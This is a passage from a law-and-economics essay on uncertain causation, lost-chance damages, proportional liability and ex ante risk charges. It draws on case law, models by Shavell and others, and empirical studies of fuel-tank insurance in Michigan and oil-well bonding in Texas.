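The last column describes Massachusetts fairly well. In a companion case, *Renzi v. Paredes*, Marshall (2008) let a family claim for a lost chance where negligence had cut the patient's prospects from better than even to less than even. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, a jury may award damages for the death or for the lost chance, but not both. Families who can prove that negligence caused the death still receive full damages. Adding proportional damages when the probability is below one half, without reducing awards when it is above, corrects the underpayment but not the overpayment. The hospital with equal numbers in the two groups would now pay the equivalent of 140 full awards for 100 deaths.

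### Thresholds and proportional liability

*Causation and Forseeability*, a survey by Ben-Shahar (2000), credits Steven Shavell's 1985 work with the main economic argument for proportional liability when the cause of an injury is uncertain. If a defendant's probability of having caused the typical injury is always below the threshold for liability, the defendant never pays and has no reason to take care. If the probability is always above the threshold, a strictly liable defendant pays for injuries it didn't cause and may give up an activity worth continuing. Under proportional liability, the defendant's total payments match the harm it causes, so it has the same incentives as if everyone knew the cause of each injury.

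Overpayment is less of a problem under negligence, because a defendant can avoid liability by taking proper care. If the tests for the patients with a 60 percent chance cost 80 million dollars and prevented only 60 million dollars of harm, a strictly liable clinic facing 100 full awards would buy them. A clinic liable only for negligence could skip them if the court recognized that they weren't worth their cost. Doctors can't be sure that it would, so the prospect of paying in full could still lead to some wasteful testing. But on this reasoning, leaving some families with nothing is the more serious problem in medical cases.

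Part of the case for a threshold is David Kaye's 1982 argument that courts should minimize the total amount by which defendants pay too much or too little. Ben-Shahar illustrates this with a $100 loss and a 40 percent chance that the defendant caused it. Under the ordinary threshold rule the defendant pays nothing, which is $100 too little 40 percent of the time, for an average error of $40. If the defendant pays $40 instead, it pays $60 too little 40 percent of the time and $40 too much 60 percent of the time, for an average error of $48.

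Kaye's calculation is correct, but it ignores how the rule affects what people do before anyone is hurt. The average error of $40 also consists entirely of underpayment, and over a hundred such cases the clinic never pays. Kaye's measure may be reasonable for a single accident between two strangers, but it seems a poor guide for a hospital or factory that imposes the same risk repeatedly.

Thresholds also have practical advantages. Saul Levmore has pointed out that a plaintiff who gets nothing without proof of causation has a strong reason to look for evidence, while one who will be paid in proportion to the probability of causation has less reason to. Shavell himself expects proportional liability to cost more to run, because more people could sue, each could sue more defendants, and courts would have to settle on an exact probability instead of deciding only whether it exceeds one half.

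### From medicine to latent disease

These arguments matter most for pollution and dangerous products, because the later a disease appears, the harder its cause usually is to establish. Suppose a chemical raises the chance of a fairly common disease from 10 to 15 percent among 10,000 people. About 1,500 will fall ill, 500 of them because of the chemical. Each patient has a one-in-three chance of being among the 500, so none can meet the ordinary standard of proof, and the company owes nothing. When statistics are the only evidence, the ordinary rule allows recovery only if the exposure more than doubles the background risk. With proportional damages, the company would pay a third of each patient's loss, the equivalent of 500 full awards.

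Courts have partly adopted this approach. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. By the time the daughters fell ill, they often could not find out which company had made the pills. California's highest court made each manufacturer liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. A company with 40 percent of the market would pay 40 percent of every victim's loss, which is about what it would have paid by fully compensating the victims it had actually injured.

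Market share is a crude measure of risk. If one company makes its product safer and its market share stays the same, its competitors also pay less in damages. Ben-Shahar describes work by Anthony Marino showing that companies will therefore invest too little in safety, though the problem shrinks as a company's market share grows. A court could avoid this problem by basing each company's share of the damages on how dangerous its product was, but the evidence for that may no longer exist decades later.

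The Massachusetts court confined its ruling to medical negligence. Marshall gave several reasons, including the good statistics available on many diseases and the many patients who arrive with a less than even chance of recovery. She also noted that a doctor undertakes to give the patient the best available chance, a promise that a careless driver has not made to a pedestrian. That distinction may explain why a patient deserves compensation for a lost chance, but it has little to do with deterrence, which is at least as weak against a polluter whose victims can never prove causation.

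Within medicine, the doctrine has spread beyond cases of death. A stroke permanently disabled Linda Mohr, who said that better treatment might have prevented or greatly reduced her disability. *Mohr v. Grantham* (Owens, 2011) extended Washington's doctrine to her claim. A dissenting judge at the Washington Supreme Court objected that patients could now hold doctors liable without proving that they had caused any real harm, while clients suing careless lawyers would still need that proof. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it could equally support extending the doctrine to lawyers.

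### How reliable are the numbers?

Justice Brachtenbach, dissenting in *Herskovits*, thought statistics about others could not show what had happened to this patient. He imagined a town with three blue cabs, owned by one company, and one yellow cab, owned by another. A cab hits a pedestrian who doesn't see its color. There is a 75 percent chance that it was blue, but if that were enough to establish liability, the blue company would have to pay for every accident involving an unidentified cab. He wanted some evidence connecting the numbers to the individual case, such as a fresh dent in a blue cab.

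The example is a good objection to awarding full damages on statistics alone. It is a much weaker objection to proportional damages, under which the blue company would pay three quarters of the cost of each accident and the yellow company one quarter. If the drivers are equally careful, each company pays for about the harm it causes. If the yellow cab's driver is unusually reckless, shares based on the number of cabs are wrong, and the court needs better evidence about risk.

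Brachtenbach also questioned the 14-point drop. The widow's expert could not say how far the tumor had developed by December 1974, so 14 points was the largest drop the delay could have caused. The survival rates also did not account for the tumor's location, which made surgery harder. Another study put two-year survival at 46.6 percent for first-stage tumors and 39.8 percent for second-stage ones, a difference of less than 7 points.

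In *Matsuyama*, Marshall answered that a small probability is not necessarily an uncertain one. An estimate of 49 percent can rest on the same evidence as an estimate of 51 percent. The ordinary rule also requires an estimate, and small errors in it can change the award far more. If full damages are $875,000, raising the estimate from 49 to 51 percent increases the award from nothing to $875,000 under the ordinary rule, but adds only $17,500 to a proportional award. Larger disagreements still have a large effect on a proportional award. The plaintiff's expert put the survival rate for Matsuyama's stage of cancer at 30 to 50 percent, and the defense expert put it at 25 to 40 percent. Assuming no chance of survival remained, the award could be anywhere from $218,750 to $437,500 across those ranges.

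Even if the chance is estimated perfectly, every family receives the wrong amount. Of the 100 patients with a 40 percent chance, about 40 would have lived with proper care, and their families receive only 40 percent of their loss. The rest would have died anyway, but their families receive the same amount. Damages for increased risk attract the same criticism, but in those cases a court could wait to see who falls ill. Waiting doesn't help here because nobody will ever know which patients would have survived, and several American judges have observed that the doctor caused this uncertainty.

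### Where courts accept the doctrine

In 2008, the Massachusetts court counted at least twenty other states and the District of Columbia whose highest courts had adopted some version of the doctrine, and ten states whose highest courts had refused. Two more had held that it did not fit their wrongful death statutes. Minnesota, one of the ten, adopted the doctrine in 2013. Oregon, which had rejected a claim under its wrongful death statute, allowed a stroke patient's claim in 2017. Legislatures, by contrast, have restricted the doctrine. After Michigan's highest court recognized lost chances in 1990, the legislature limited such claims to patients whose chance had been above 50 percent, who least need the doctrine.

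England came close to allowing damages for a patient's lost chance of recovery. Malcolm Gregg's doctor dismissed a lump under his arm as harmless fat when it was a lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. According to the law firm CMS, the trial judge found that a nine-month delay in treatment had cut Gregg's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v. Scott* (Nicholls, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2005). Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that a patient who loses a 45 percent prospect of recovery loses something as real as one who loses a 55 percent prospect. Lord Hoffmann considered allowing such claims so radical a change that only Parliament should make it.

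Baroness Hale, also in the majority, saw that the same reasoning would apply to strong claims as well as weak ones. If a patient with a 42 percent chance could recover 42 percent of full damages, a doctor sued by a patient with a 60 percent chance would ask to pay only 60 percent. Many people who now receive full damages would receive less, and every case would need expert evidence on percentages. Shavell's analysis recommends these lower awards, but a judge mainly concerned with compensating injured people has reason to dislike them. English judges value lost chances in other settings. In 1911, a woman wrongly excluded from the final stage of a beauty contest recovered damages for her lost chance of a prize.

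Australia's High Court rejected a medical claim for loss of chance in *Tabet v Gett* (2010), a case about a day's delay in scanning a girl with a brain tumor. Australian courts do, however, compensate lost commercial opportunities. French courts apply the doctrine, which they call *perte d'une chance*, much more widely. A patient whose surgeon failed to warn her about a risk can claim for the lost chance of avoiding it by refusing the operation, and a client whose lawyer missed a deadline can claim for the lost chance of winning. The award must be less than the full value of what the claimant might have gained.

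### Waiting for the bad outcome

Most courts that accept the doctrine have applied it after the patient has died or suffered the disability. The Massachusetts judges expressly left open whether a patient could sue earlier. King wrote again in 1998, opposing early claims and suggesting changes to limitation periods so that patients could sue once the harm appeared.

Indiana's highest court allowed a claim before the outcome was known in *Alexander v. Scheid* (2000). A doctor had failed to follow up on a suspicious chest X-ray, and by the time of the lawsuit the patient's lung cancer was in remission. The court let her seek damages for her reduced life expectancy without waiting to see whether the cancer returned. Connecticut's highest court had gone further in some respects in *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990). Because of a surgeon's mistake, a woman had lost part of her intestine and had an 8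 to 16 percent chance of a future bowel obstruction. The court held that she could recover the damages for an obstruction multiplied by its probability. Both women already had a physical injury, unlike the neighbors in most pollution cases.

Gregg was still alive when the House of Lords ruled, about ten years after the mistaken diagnosis. An award for the 17 percentage points he had lost would have compensated him for a death that had not happened. But in the example of patients whose chance falls from 45 to 15 percent, the doctor's total payments match the harm the mistakes cause only if survivors like him are paid too.

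When people can't sue until the harm occurs, proportional damages solve the problem of proving causation, but the actor can still discount the payment or become insolvent before it falls due. Birnbaum first failed to order tests in 1995, and the jury reached its verdict in 2004. Malpractice insurance makes it fairly likely that a doctor can still pay after nine years. A company whose chemical raised its neighbors' risk from 10 to 15 percent might owe a third of each patient's loss thirty years later, and by then the company may no longer exist.

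## Setting a charge equal to expected harm

A government that doubts whether the company will still exist in thirty years could make it pay when it releases the chemical. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after the British economist Arthur Pigou. Governments have used such taxes mainly against pollution. A risk charge extends the idea to harm that may never happen. Logue (2016), in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, describes how an official would set one: estimate the future harm, then discount it for the chance that it won't occur and for the time before it does. As a formula:

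Charge = the sum, over all possible harms, of p × h / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability of a harm given the care the actor has taken, h is its size, t is the number of years before it occurs, and r is society's discount rate.

In the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of 10 million dollars of harm in ten years, the charge is 74,409 dollars at a 3 percent discount rate. A 50,000-dollar precaution removes both the risk and the charge, so the actor takes it and saves 24,409 dollars. The same actor ignored the threat of damages, which it valued at only 22,538 dollars because it discounted the future at 12 percent and might not survive ten years. Its discount rate and chance of survival don't reduce the charge, because the charge is due today.

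An early charge also affects managers who expect to leave before any lawsuit. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle, 2015) makes this argument, and Logue accepts it, though he defends late penalties in some settings. He thinks even a short-sighted executive would find a tax hard to ignore. Galle also worries that companies will persuade a government to drop a late penalty before it falls due. Companies can lobby against an early charge too, but they have less to gain once they have paid it.

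### Why a flat charge doesn't buy care

The precaution was worthwhile for the actor because it reduced the charge. Suppose instead that the authority can't tell who has taken the precaution and so charges every actor 74,409 dollars for the activity. An actor that earns 100,000 dollars from the activity will go ahead without the precaution and keep 25,591 dollars. Society would be better off by 24,409 dollars if the actor took the precaution, but the actor would then pay for both the precaution and the full charge, and would lose money. An actor that earns only 60,000 dollars will give up the activity, even though the activity would have produced a gain of 10,000 dollars with the precaution.

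Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proves the general point, using oil tankers as an example. An operator makes x voyages, which bring a benefit of b(x), and spends e on precautions for each one. The expected harm of a voyage is y(e), which falls as e rises. If the operator owes a tax of t per voyage, it maximizes b(x) − (t + e)x. Because t doesn't depend on e, precautions only add to the operator's costs, so it takes none. The best tax is then y(0), the expected harm of a voyage without precautions. With this tax, operators make the right number of voyages given that they take no precautions, but each voyage is more dangerous than it should be.

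Suppose an operator spends e on care, which leaves expected harm of y(e). Under strict liability, if victims sue with probability p, the operator minimizes p × y(e) + e, while society wants it to minimize y(e) + e. The operator therefore takes some care, but not enough. Officials could in principle lower the tax for careful operators, but Shavell points out that precautions may be expensive to verify, or operators may choose them after the tax is set. For example, a tanker company can decide whether to hire a pilot boat as the ship approaches the port.

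A flat tax also charges safe and dangerous ships the same amount. Suppose one tanker causes expected harm of 20,000 dollars per voyage and another, with a weaker hull, causes 180,000. For each ship, the first voyage of the year is worth 190,000 dollars to its owner, and each later voyage is worth 20,000 less than the one before. The best flat tax is the average expected harm, 100,000 dollars per voyage. The table compares this tax with damages that victims collect after only some spills.

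| What the owners pay | Voyages by the safe ship | Voyages by the dangerous ship | Loss compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ship's own expected harm | 9 | 1 | $0 |
| A flat tax of $100,000 per voyage | 5 | 5 | $320,000 |
| Full damages after 60% of spills | 9 | 5 | $160,000 |
| Full damages after 30% of spills | 10 | 7 | $370,000 |

Damages do better than the tax when victims sue after 60 percent of spills and worse when they sue after 30 percent. Shavell proves that there is always a threshold likelihood of suit above which damages do better. He conjectures that taxes work better against pollution of the air or of large bodies of water, because a ton of a pollutant does about the same harm whoever emits it and victims struggle to prove where it came from. For most other dangers, including oil spills and crane accidents, he expects liability to work better. But his model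 leaves out delay and insolvency, both of which favor the tax.

### Watching acts or waiting for accidents

A risk charge is a type of what Shavell elsewhere calls an act-based sanction, which the state imposes for dangerous behavior whether or not it hurts anyone. Damages are a harm-based sanction. The state can also physically prevent an act, for instance by fencing off a reservoir so nobody can pollute it. Acting before harm occurs makes most sense when officials know more about the danger than the actor does. If they know that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer doesn't, the threat of a lawsuit won't change what he sprays, although officials could also tell him about the risk. Logue gives the example of a couple who run a small roadside hotel and don't realize how much danger their guests face without sprinklers.

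Donald Wittman's 1977 article *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* draws a similar distinction between monitoring inputs, such as how fast people drive, and monitoring outputs, such as the accidents they have. The better choice depends partly on which is cheaper to monitor.

Accidents are usually reported, but an authority that charges for risky acts has to find and assess every act itself. If 1 act in 100 causes harm and each resulting lawsuit costs 300,000 dollars, liability costs an average of 3,000 dollars per act to administer. A charge costs less to administer only if the authority can find and assess each act for less than that. If only 1 act in 100,000 causes harm, the limit falls to 3 dollars. *The Corrective Tax Versus Liability As Solutions* (Shavell, 2010) lists the lower administrative cost of liability among the reasons why governments rely on it much more than on taxes,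 except against pollution.

The authority could save money by inspecting a random tenth of acts and charging ten times as much for each one inspected. The average charge would stay the same, but an actor selected for inspection would owe about 744,000 dollars instead of 74,409. Many actors couldn't pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

### Delay exchanged for estimation error

Charging early removes the problem of delay, but it makes the actor's incentive depend on an estimate of the risk. The charge of 74,409 dollars was correct because the risk estimator knew that the probability of harm was 1 percent. If she had estimated it at 0.68 percent, the charge would have been 50,598 dollars, and the actor would still have taken the 50,000-dollar precaution. At 0.4 percent, the charge would have been 29,764 dollars, and the actor would have paid it and skipped the precaution.

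Even the poor estimate gives the actor more reason to be careful than the threat of damages did. The actor valued that threat at $22,538, which would equal the charge if the estimator put the probability at 0.3 percent. The estimator would have to underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three to weaken the incentive as much as delay and possible insolvency do in this example.

She could also overestimate it. At 1.4 percent, the charge would be 104,173 dollars. If the only available precaution cost 90,000 dollars, the actor would take it, although it would prevent only 74,409 dollars of expected harm. Errors that cancel out on average still lead some actors to make the wrong choice. If half of all actors face charges based on 0.4 percent and the other half on 1.6 percent, the average charge is right, but half of the actors skip the 50,000-dollar precaution.

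The official also has to choose a discount rate, which Logue notes can be controversial. With the correct probability, raising the rate from 7 to 8 percent lowers the charge from 50,835 to 46,319 dollars, and the actor no longer takes the precaution.

Courts have an easier task because they measure harm that has already happened instead of predicting harm that may not happen. But Logue points out that under liability, the actor still has to predict the harm when it decides how careful to be. An actor that wrongly puts its own risk at 0.4 percent will skip the precaution despite the threat of damages, even if it is patient and certain to pay. The choice is therefore partly between an official's forecast and the actor's. Logue sees a fairly strong case for late penalties, alone or together with early regulation, when the actor is a large manufacturer that knows its products better than the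 government does and can afford to pay for the harm they cause.

Latency makes the official's forecast worse too. 500 similar acts would cause about five harms if the risk were 1 percent and about two if it were 0.4 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance, and in this example she would have to wait ten years to see it. For a long time, a charge on a new kind of activity with delayed effects will depend mostly on laboratory studies, models and expert judgment.

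### After the actor has paid

Once an actor has paid the charge, it has no financial reason to limit the danger. Suppose that four years after the act, a 20,000-dollar repair would halve the remaining risk. The harm is then six years away, so its discounted expected value is 83,748 dollars, and the repair would save society 41,874 dollars. The actor would save nothing because it has already paid the charge, so it does not make the repair.

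Liability works better here because the threat of damages grows as the harm gets closer. By the fourth year, even the impatient and possibly short-lived actor in the example would value the reduction in its expected damages at about 20,450 dollars, just enough to pay for the repair.

The authority could give the same incentive by refunding 41,874 dollars as soon as the actor proves it has made the repair. The refund has to depend on how much the danger has fallen, not on whether harm eventually occurs. If the authority instead returned the whole charge with interest to everyone whose act caused no harm, 99 actors out of 100 would get their money back. An actor as patient as society would then expect to lose only 744 dollars by taking the risk.

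For a continuing activity, the authority can charge one year at a time. A company that stores solvent would pay each January for the harm expected in the coming year, so a better tank would reduce its next bill. But a charge on the solvent in the tank gives the company no reason to clean up what has already leaked into the ground. The authority would have to charge for that as well, and the company may have closed by then.

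### Two payments for one risk

If an actor pays the charge and remains fully liable, deducting the charge from any later damages does little to prevent double payment. In the example, the charge grows to 100,000 dollars after ten years of interest at 3 percent, so deducting it from damages of 10 million dollars leaves 9.9 million to pay. For a patient actor certain to pay any damages owed, a 1 percent chance of owing that amount is equivalent to a cost of 73,665 dollars on the day of the act. Adding the charge brings the actor's total cost to 148,074 dollars, almost twice what the risk is worth.

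The legislature has to reduce the charge in advance by the damages the actor can expect to pay. Shavell reaches this result in his tanker model. He would keep full liability and tax only the expected harm from cases that escape suit, which is (1 − p) times the total expected harm if p is the probability that victims sue. If a voyage has an expected harm of 100 and victims sue after 60 percent of spills, the tax is 40. He keeps full liability because damages automatically depend on how dangerous the ship was, while the tax doesn't. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), also favors combining liability with safety regulation.

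The combination works less well when harm appears late. The actor in the running example values the threat of damages at 22,538 dollars, so a charge of 51,871 dollars would bring the total to the correct 74,409. But if that charge is flat, the 50,000-dollar precaution saves the actor only the 22,538 dollars in expected damages, so the actor still doesn't take it. The charge has to fall when the actor takes care. The authority would also need to know how steeply the actor discounts the future and how likely the actor is to fail, both of which vary from company to company.

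A simpler alternative would be for the charge to replace liability. An actor that had paid the charge would owe nothing more, and victims would claim from the state. But a court could no longer correct a charge that turned out to be far too low, and the actor would have more reason to hide information about the danger, since nobody could sue over it later.

### Victims and people who cannot pay

To compensate victims, the government could invest the charges in a fund. If 10,000 actors each paid the correct charge, the fund would start with 744 million dollars and grow to 1 billion in ten years at 3 percent, enough to pay 10 million dollars for each of the 100 expected harms. With only 100 actors, the fund could cover one harm, but the chance of two or more would be about 26 percent. In that case, the government would need to cover the shortfall or make victims accept less.

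Collecting the charge in advance also keeps out actors with too little money for the threat of damages to deter them. An actor with 10,000 dollars can't start the activity until it has 74,409 dollars for the charge or 50,000 dollars for the precaution.

The charge will also stop some useful activity. Suppose a new company has 60,000 dollars and a project that will earn 90,000 within the year but can't be made any safer. The project is worth more than its expected harm, but the company can't pay the charge with money it hasn't earned yet. Galle observes that the timing of regulation wouldn't matter if information and rationality were perfect and credit or insurance markets were complete. A bank would then lend the company the 14,409 dollars it lacks. A real bank may refuse if it can't judge the project, so the charge would favor established companies over new ones with equally good plans.

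### Gross or net risk

Many acts that endanger one person make another safer, or replace one danger with a different one. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, imagines a doctor choosing between two equally useful treatments. Treatment A has a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 50,000 to the patient's left arm, and treatment B has a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 40,000 to the right arm. The expected harms are 500 and 400, so a doctor who carelessly chooses A adds only 100 to the expected harm. But if A injures the patient, a court will award the full 50,000, so the doctor's expected liability is 500.

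If the doctor makes this mistake with 100 patients, about one suffers the larger injury and about one other avoids the smaller one. The mistakes cause a net loss of 10,000, but the doctor pays 50,000 in damages. Porat would reduce the damages to 10,000 to match the net loss. He expects that without this reduction, doctors who fear being wrongly found negligent would spend too much on protecting themselves. For example, they might choose treatment B even when it costs 150 more than A and reduces expected harm by only 100.

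The injured patient would then receive a fifth of the loss. Porat accepts this in *Offsetting Risks* (2007) and would leave private or social insurance to cover the rest. Someone who thinks tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the harm they cause will find this hard to accept, because sparing another person's right arm does not repair the patient's left arm.

A risk charge would avoid the conflict in Porat's medical example if it applied to both treatments. The doctor would owe 500 for A and 400 for B, so choosing A would cost the doctor 100 more. Damages for negligence distort the choice because a doctor who chooses B owes nothing.

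The distortion returns if the authority charges for one option but not the other. Porat also describes a driver who rushes a wounded passenger to the hospital. Speeding raises the expected harm to pedestrians by 500 and lowers the expected harm to the passenger by 400, so a charge on gross risk would be 500 and a charge on net risk would be 100. If speeding lowered the passenger's expected harm by 600, it would be the safer choice overall. A gross charge of 500 would still discourage it, because the driver would pay nothing for the added risk to the passenger from driving slowly.

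Charging for net risk gives the right incentive in this case, but it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate the good they do. It can also reward them twice. Patients already pay a drug company for the protection its drug gives them, so the company shouldn't also get a discount on the charge for it. And a net charge of 100 would not raise enough to compensate the pedestrians, who bear 500 of expected harm. Deductions are best suited to benefits to outsiders that the actor can prove and isn't already paid for.

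### Fees for satellites in orbit

Colliding satellites leave debris that may destroy others. A satellite operator has reason to consider the danger to its own fleet, but not to everybody else's. Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed a yearly charge for this danger in their 2020 article *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*. They combined an economic model of commercial launches with a physical model of how debris builds up in low orbit. The best fee in their model rises by 14 percent a year and reaches about 235,000 dollars per satellite in 2040. An operator with a satellite in orbit from 2040 through 2044 would pay about 1.55 million dollars in total.

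They project that the fee would raise the industry's long-run value from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. They also find that removing debris without charging a fee can sometimes worsen the economic damage, because cleaner orbits encourage more launches. These figures come from one model, and the number of working satellites has grown severalfold since they published it, so the right fee today could be quite different.

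A charge for expected harm works better in orbit than in most places. Tracking stations can detect which satellites are there, whereas the owner of a satellite hit by a small fragment may never find out where it came from. Because the fee is annual, it also gives operators a reason to bring a satellite down once it stops earning money, which a single charge at launch would not. However, a uniform fee wouldn't reward operators for making their satellites less likely to break up. Governments could partly fix this by varying the fee by orbit, since some orbits are more crowded than others. All governments would also have to charge the fee, or operators would register their satellites in countries that didn't.

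### The price of dangerous research

Some research on pathogens carries a small risk that an accident will start a pandemic. Its supporters think it helps the world prepare for one, but its critics think the danger is too great. An evaluation for the American government put numbers on the risks but could describe the benefits only in words, so officials couldn't easily compare them. In their 2017 article *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie suggested turning the risk into a price and adding it to the cost of the project. Scientists on funding committees would then judge, as they usually do, whether the research was worth its total cost.

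Suppose a three-year project has a budget of 1 million dollars, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that does 1 trillion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, so with the charge the project would compete for funding as if it cost 4 million. If a safer laboratory cut the chance of an accident by 90 percent, the total would fall to 1.3 million. The charge would give both the researchers and their funder a reason to pay for safety, even if one government department paid it to another.

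It is difficult to agree on the probability of harm. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in a single laboratory could cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such research, replied that an outbreak from his laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even at only 1 million dollars per death, the first estimate would imply a charge of between 2 billion and 1.4 trillion dollars a year, which nobody would pay, while Fouchier's would imply a charge of practically nothing.

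Farquhar and his coauthors offer two ways to set the price. The government could commission a central risk assessment, or require laboratories to buy liability insurance and let insurers estimate the risk. Insurers have a reason to be accurate because they could lose their own money if they underestimate the danger. But an insurer with 10 billion dollars can't lose more than that in a trillion-dollar pandemic. Unless the government charged separately for the rest of the risk, the premium would cover only about a hundredth of the expected harm.

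## What happened when firms had to insure or post bonds

No insurer could pay for a pandemic, but for smaller dangers a government can require companies to buy insurance and let insurers set the price. In the running example of a 1 percent chance of 10 million dollars of harm in ten years, an insurer with no other costs would charge 74,409 dollars, the same as a correct risk charge. The insurer charges nothing if the company shows that it has taken the 50,000-dollar precaution, so the company takes it.

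Suppose the company must instead post a cash bond of 10 million dollars, which the state will return with 3 percent interest after ten years if no harm has occurred. Victims could then collect even if the company had closed. But the company would lose the money only in year ten, so at its discount rate of 12 percent, it would value the 1 percent chance of losing it at just 32,197 dollars and skip the precaution. Tying up the deposit would also cost the company about 5.7 million dollars in today's terms, 76 times the expected harm. Cash bonds are better suited to costs that are almost certain to arise, such as plugging a worn-out oil well.

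A company can instead buy a surety bond, in which an insurer or similar firm (the surety) promises to pay if the company doesn't. *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, by the insurance broker AssuredPartners, explains that the bond guarantees payment but doesn't transfer risk, because the company remains responsible for the cost. The surety charges a fee, and if it charges more to companies that are likely to default, those companies pay for some of their risk immediately.

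Coverage usually has to be compulsory, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. The price also has to depend on the company's own risk, or it gives the company no more reason to take care than a flat tax would. The insurer or surety must also be able to pay when the claim arrives, perhaps long after the company stops paying premiums. A Texas bill, Zwiener's *H.B. No. 3044*, addresses this by letting an insurance policy for plugging a particular well replace a bond only if the policy is fully prepaid and names the state as its owner.

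### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations store fuel in underground tanks, and older steel tanks corrode and leak into groundwater. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a serious leak can easily cost more than all their future profits are worth. In 1988 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency therefore required most tank owners to carry at least $1 million in coverage per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, financed mostly by fuel taxes. Owners paid a flat fee, typically $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or rusting.

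By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to find private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether risk-based premiums prevent leaks.

Private premiums varied widely. In 2004 one large insurer charged 185 dollars a year for a new double-walled tank and 1,850 dollars for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and it added 10 to 20 percent after a leak. A privately insured station could save about 3,300 dollars in premiums by replacing three 25-year-old tanks one year early, while a station covered by a state fund would have saved nothing. Yin and colleagues estimate that paying for the replacement a year sooner would cost the owner about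 2,700 dollars, so early replacement was worth it with private insurance.

The researchers had records of about 236,000 tanks and of reported leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. They compared each state's average yearly leak rate before and after 1995, leaving out that year because Michigan switched mid-year. Leak rates fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998, but they fell most in Michigan.

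| State | Cover after the switch | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 3.95 per 100 facilities and Illinois's by 2.42. The difference, 1.53, is 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 facilities, this is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. The average cleanup cost 125,000 dollars, so Michigan avoided about 400 million dollars of cleanup. This figure excludes any harm to health and what owners spent on better tanks.

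The estimate assumes that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate without private insurance had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. Private insurance would then account for just under 2,000 avoided leaks and about $245 million, which is still a large effect.

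About the same share of gas stations closed in Michigan as in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier, which explains about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The other half came from stations that stayed open. In Michigan, these stations reduced their number of tanks by 16 percent and had as many tanks over 20 years old as before, while in Illinois the number of such old tanks per station rose by 31 percent.

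Some owners may have stopped reporting leaks once a leak could raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because hiding a leak can bring a federal penalty of $11,000 a day and regulators require an inspection when an owner removes a tank. A bigger limitation is that only Michigan switched. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for some other change that happened only in Michigan. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, and the researchers recommended repeating the study in those states.

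The study also compares two systems in which owners paid every year and someone else guaranteed the cleanup. It is good evidence that risk-based premiums prevent more leaks than flat fees, but it does not compare early payment with damages a court awards years later.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

A Texas law adopted in 2001 provides a closer comparison, because many oil and gas producers had no real coverage before it. Producers are supposed to plug wells they no longer use. If a producer goes bankrupt first, it leaves "orphan wells", which can pollute groundwater and leak methane until the state plugs them. Texas nominally required a bond, but House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), an analysis for state legislators, lists several cheap alternatives, including a $100 annual fee for producers with good environmental records. Others could pay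 3 percent of the bond or give the state a claim on their equipment. Texas had already plugged more than 16,500 abandoned wells.

The new law removed these alternatives or raised their price. According to House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), a producer could cover all its wells with a bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, or $250,000 for 100 or more. The main alternative was a yearly fee of 12.5 percent of the bond.

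Boomhower (2019) studied the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The rule took effect for each producer when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the producer had first registered, so during that year some producers needed a bond while otherwise similar ones did not yet. The paper's online appendix gives results for producers divided by output into five equal groups. In the table, a lease is a tract on which a company produces oil or gas.

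| Producers by output | Left the industry in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect | Orphan wells per lease left by departing producers, before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 0.086 | 0.027 |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 0.051 | 0.046 |
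| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.021 | 0.005 |

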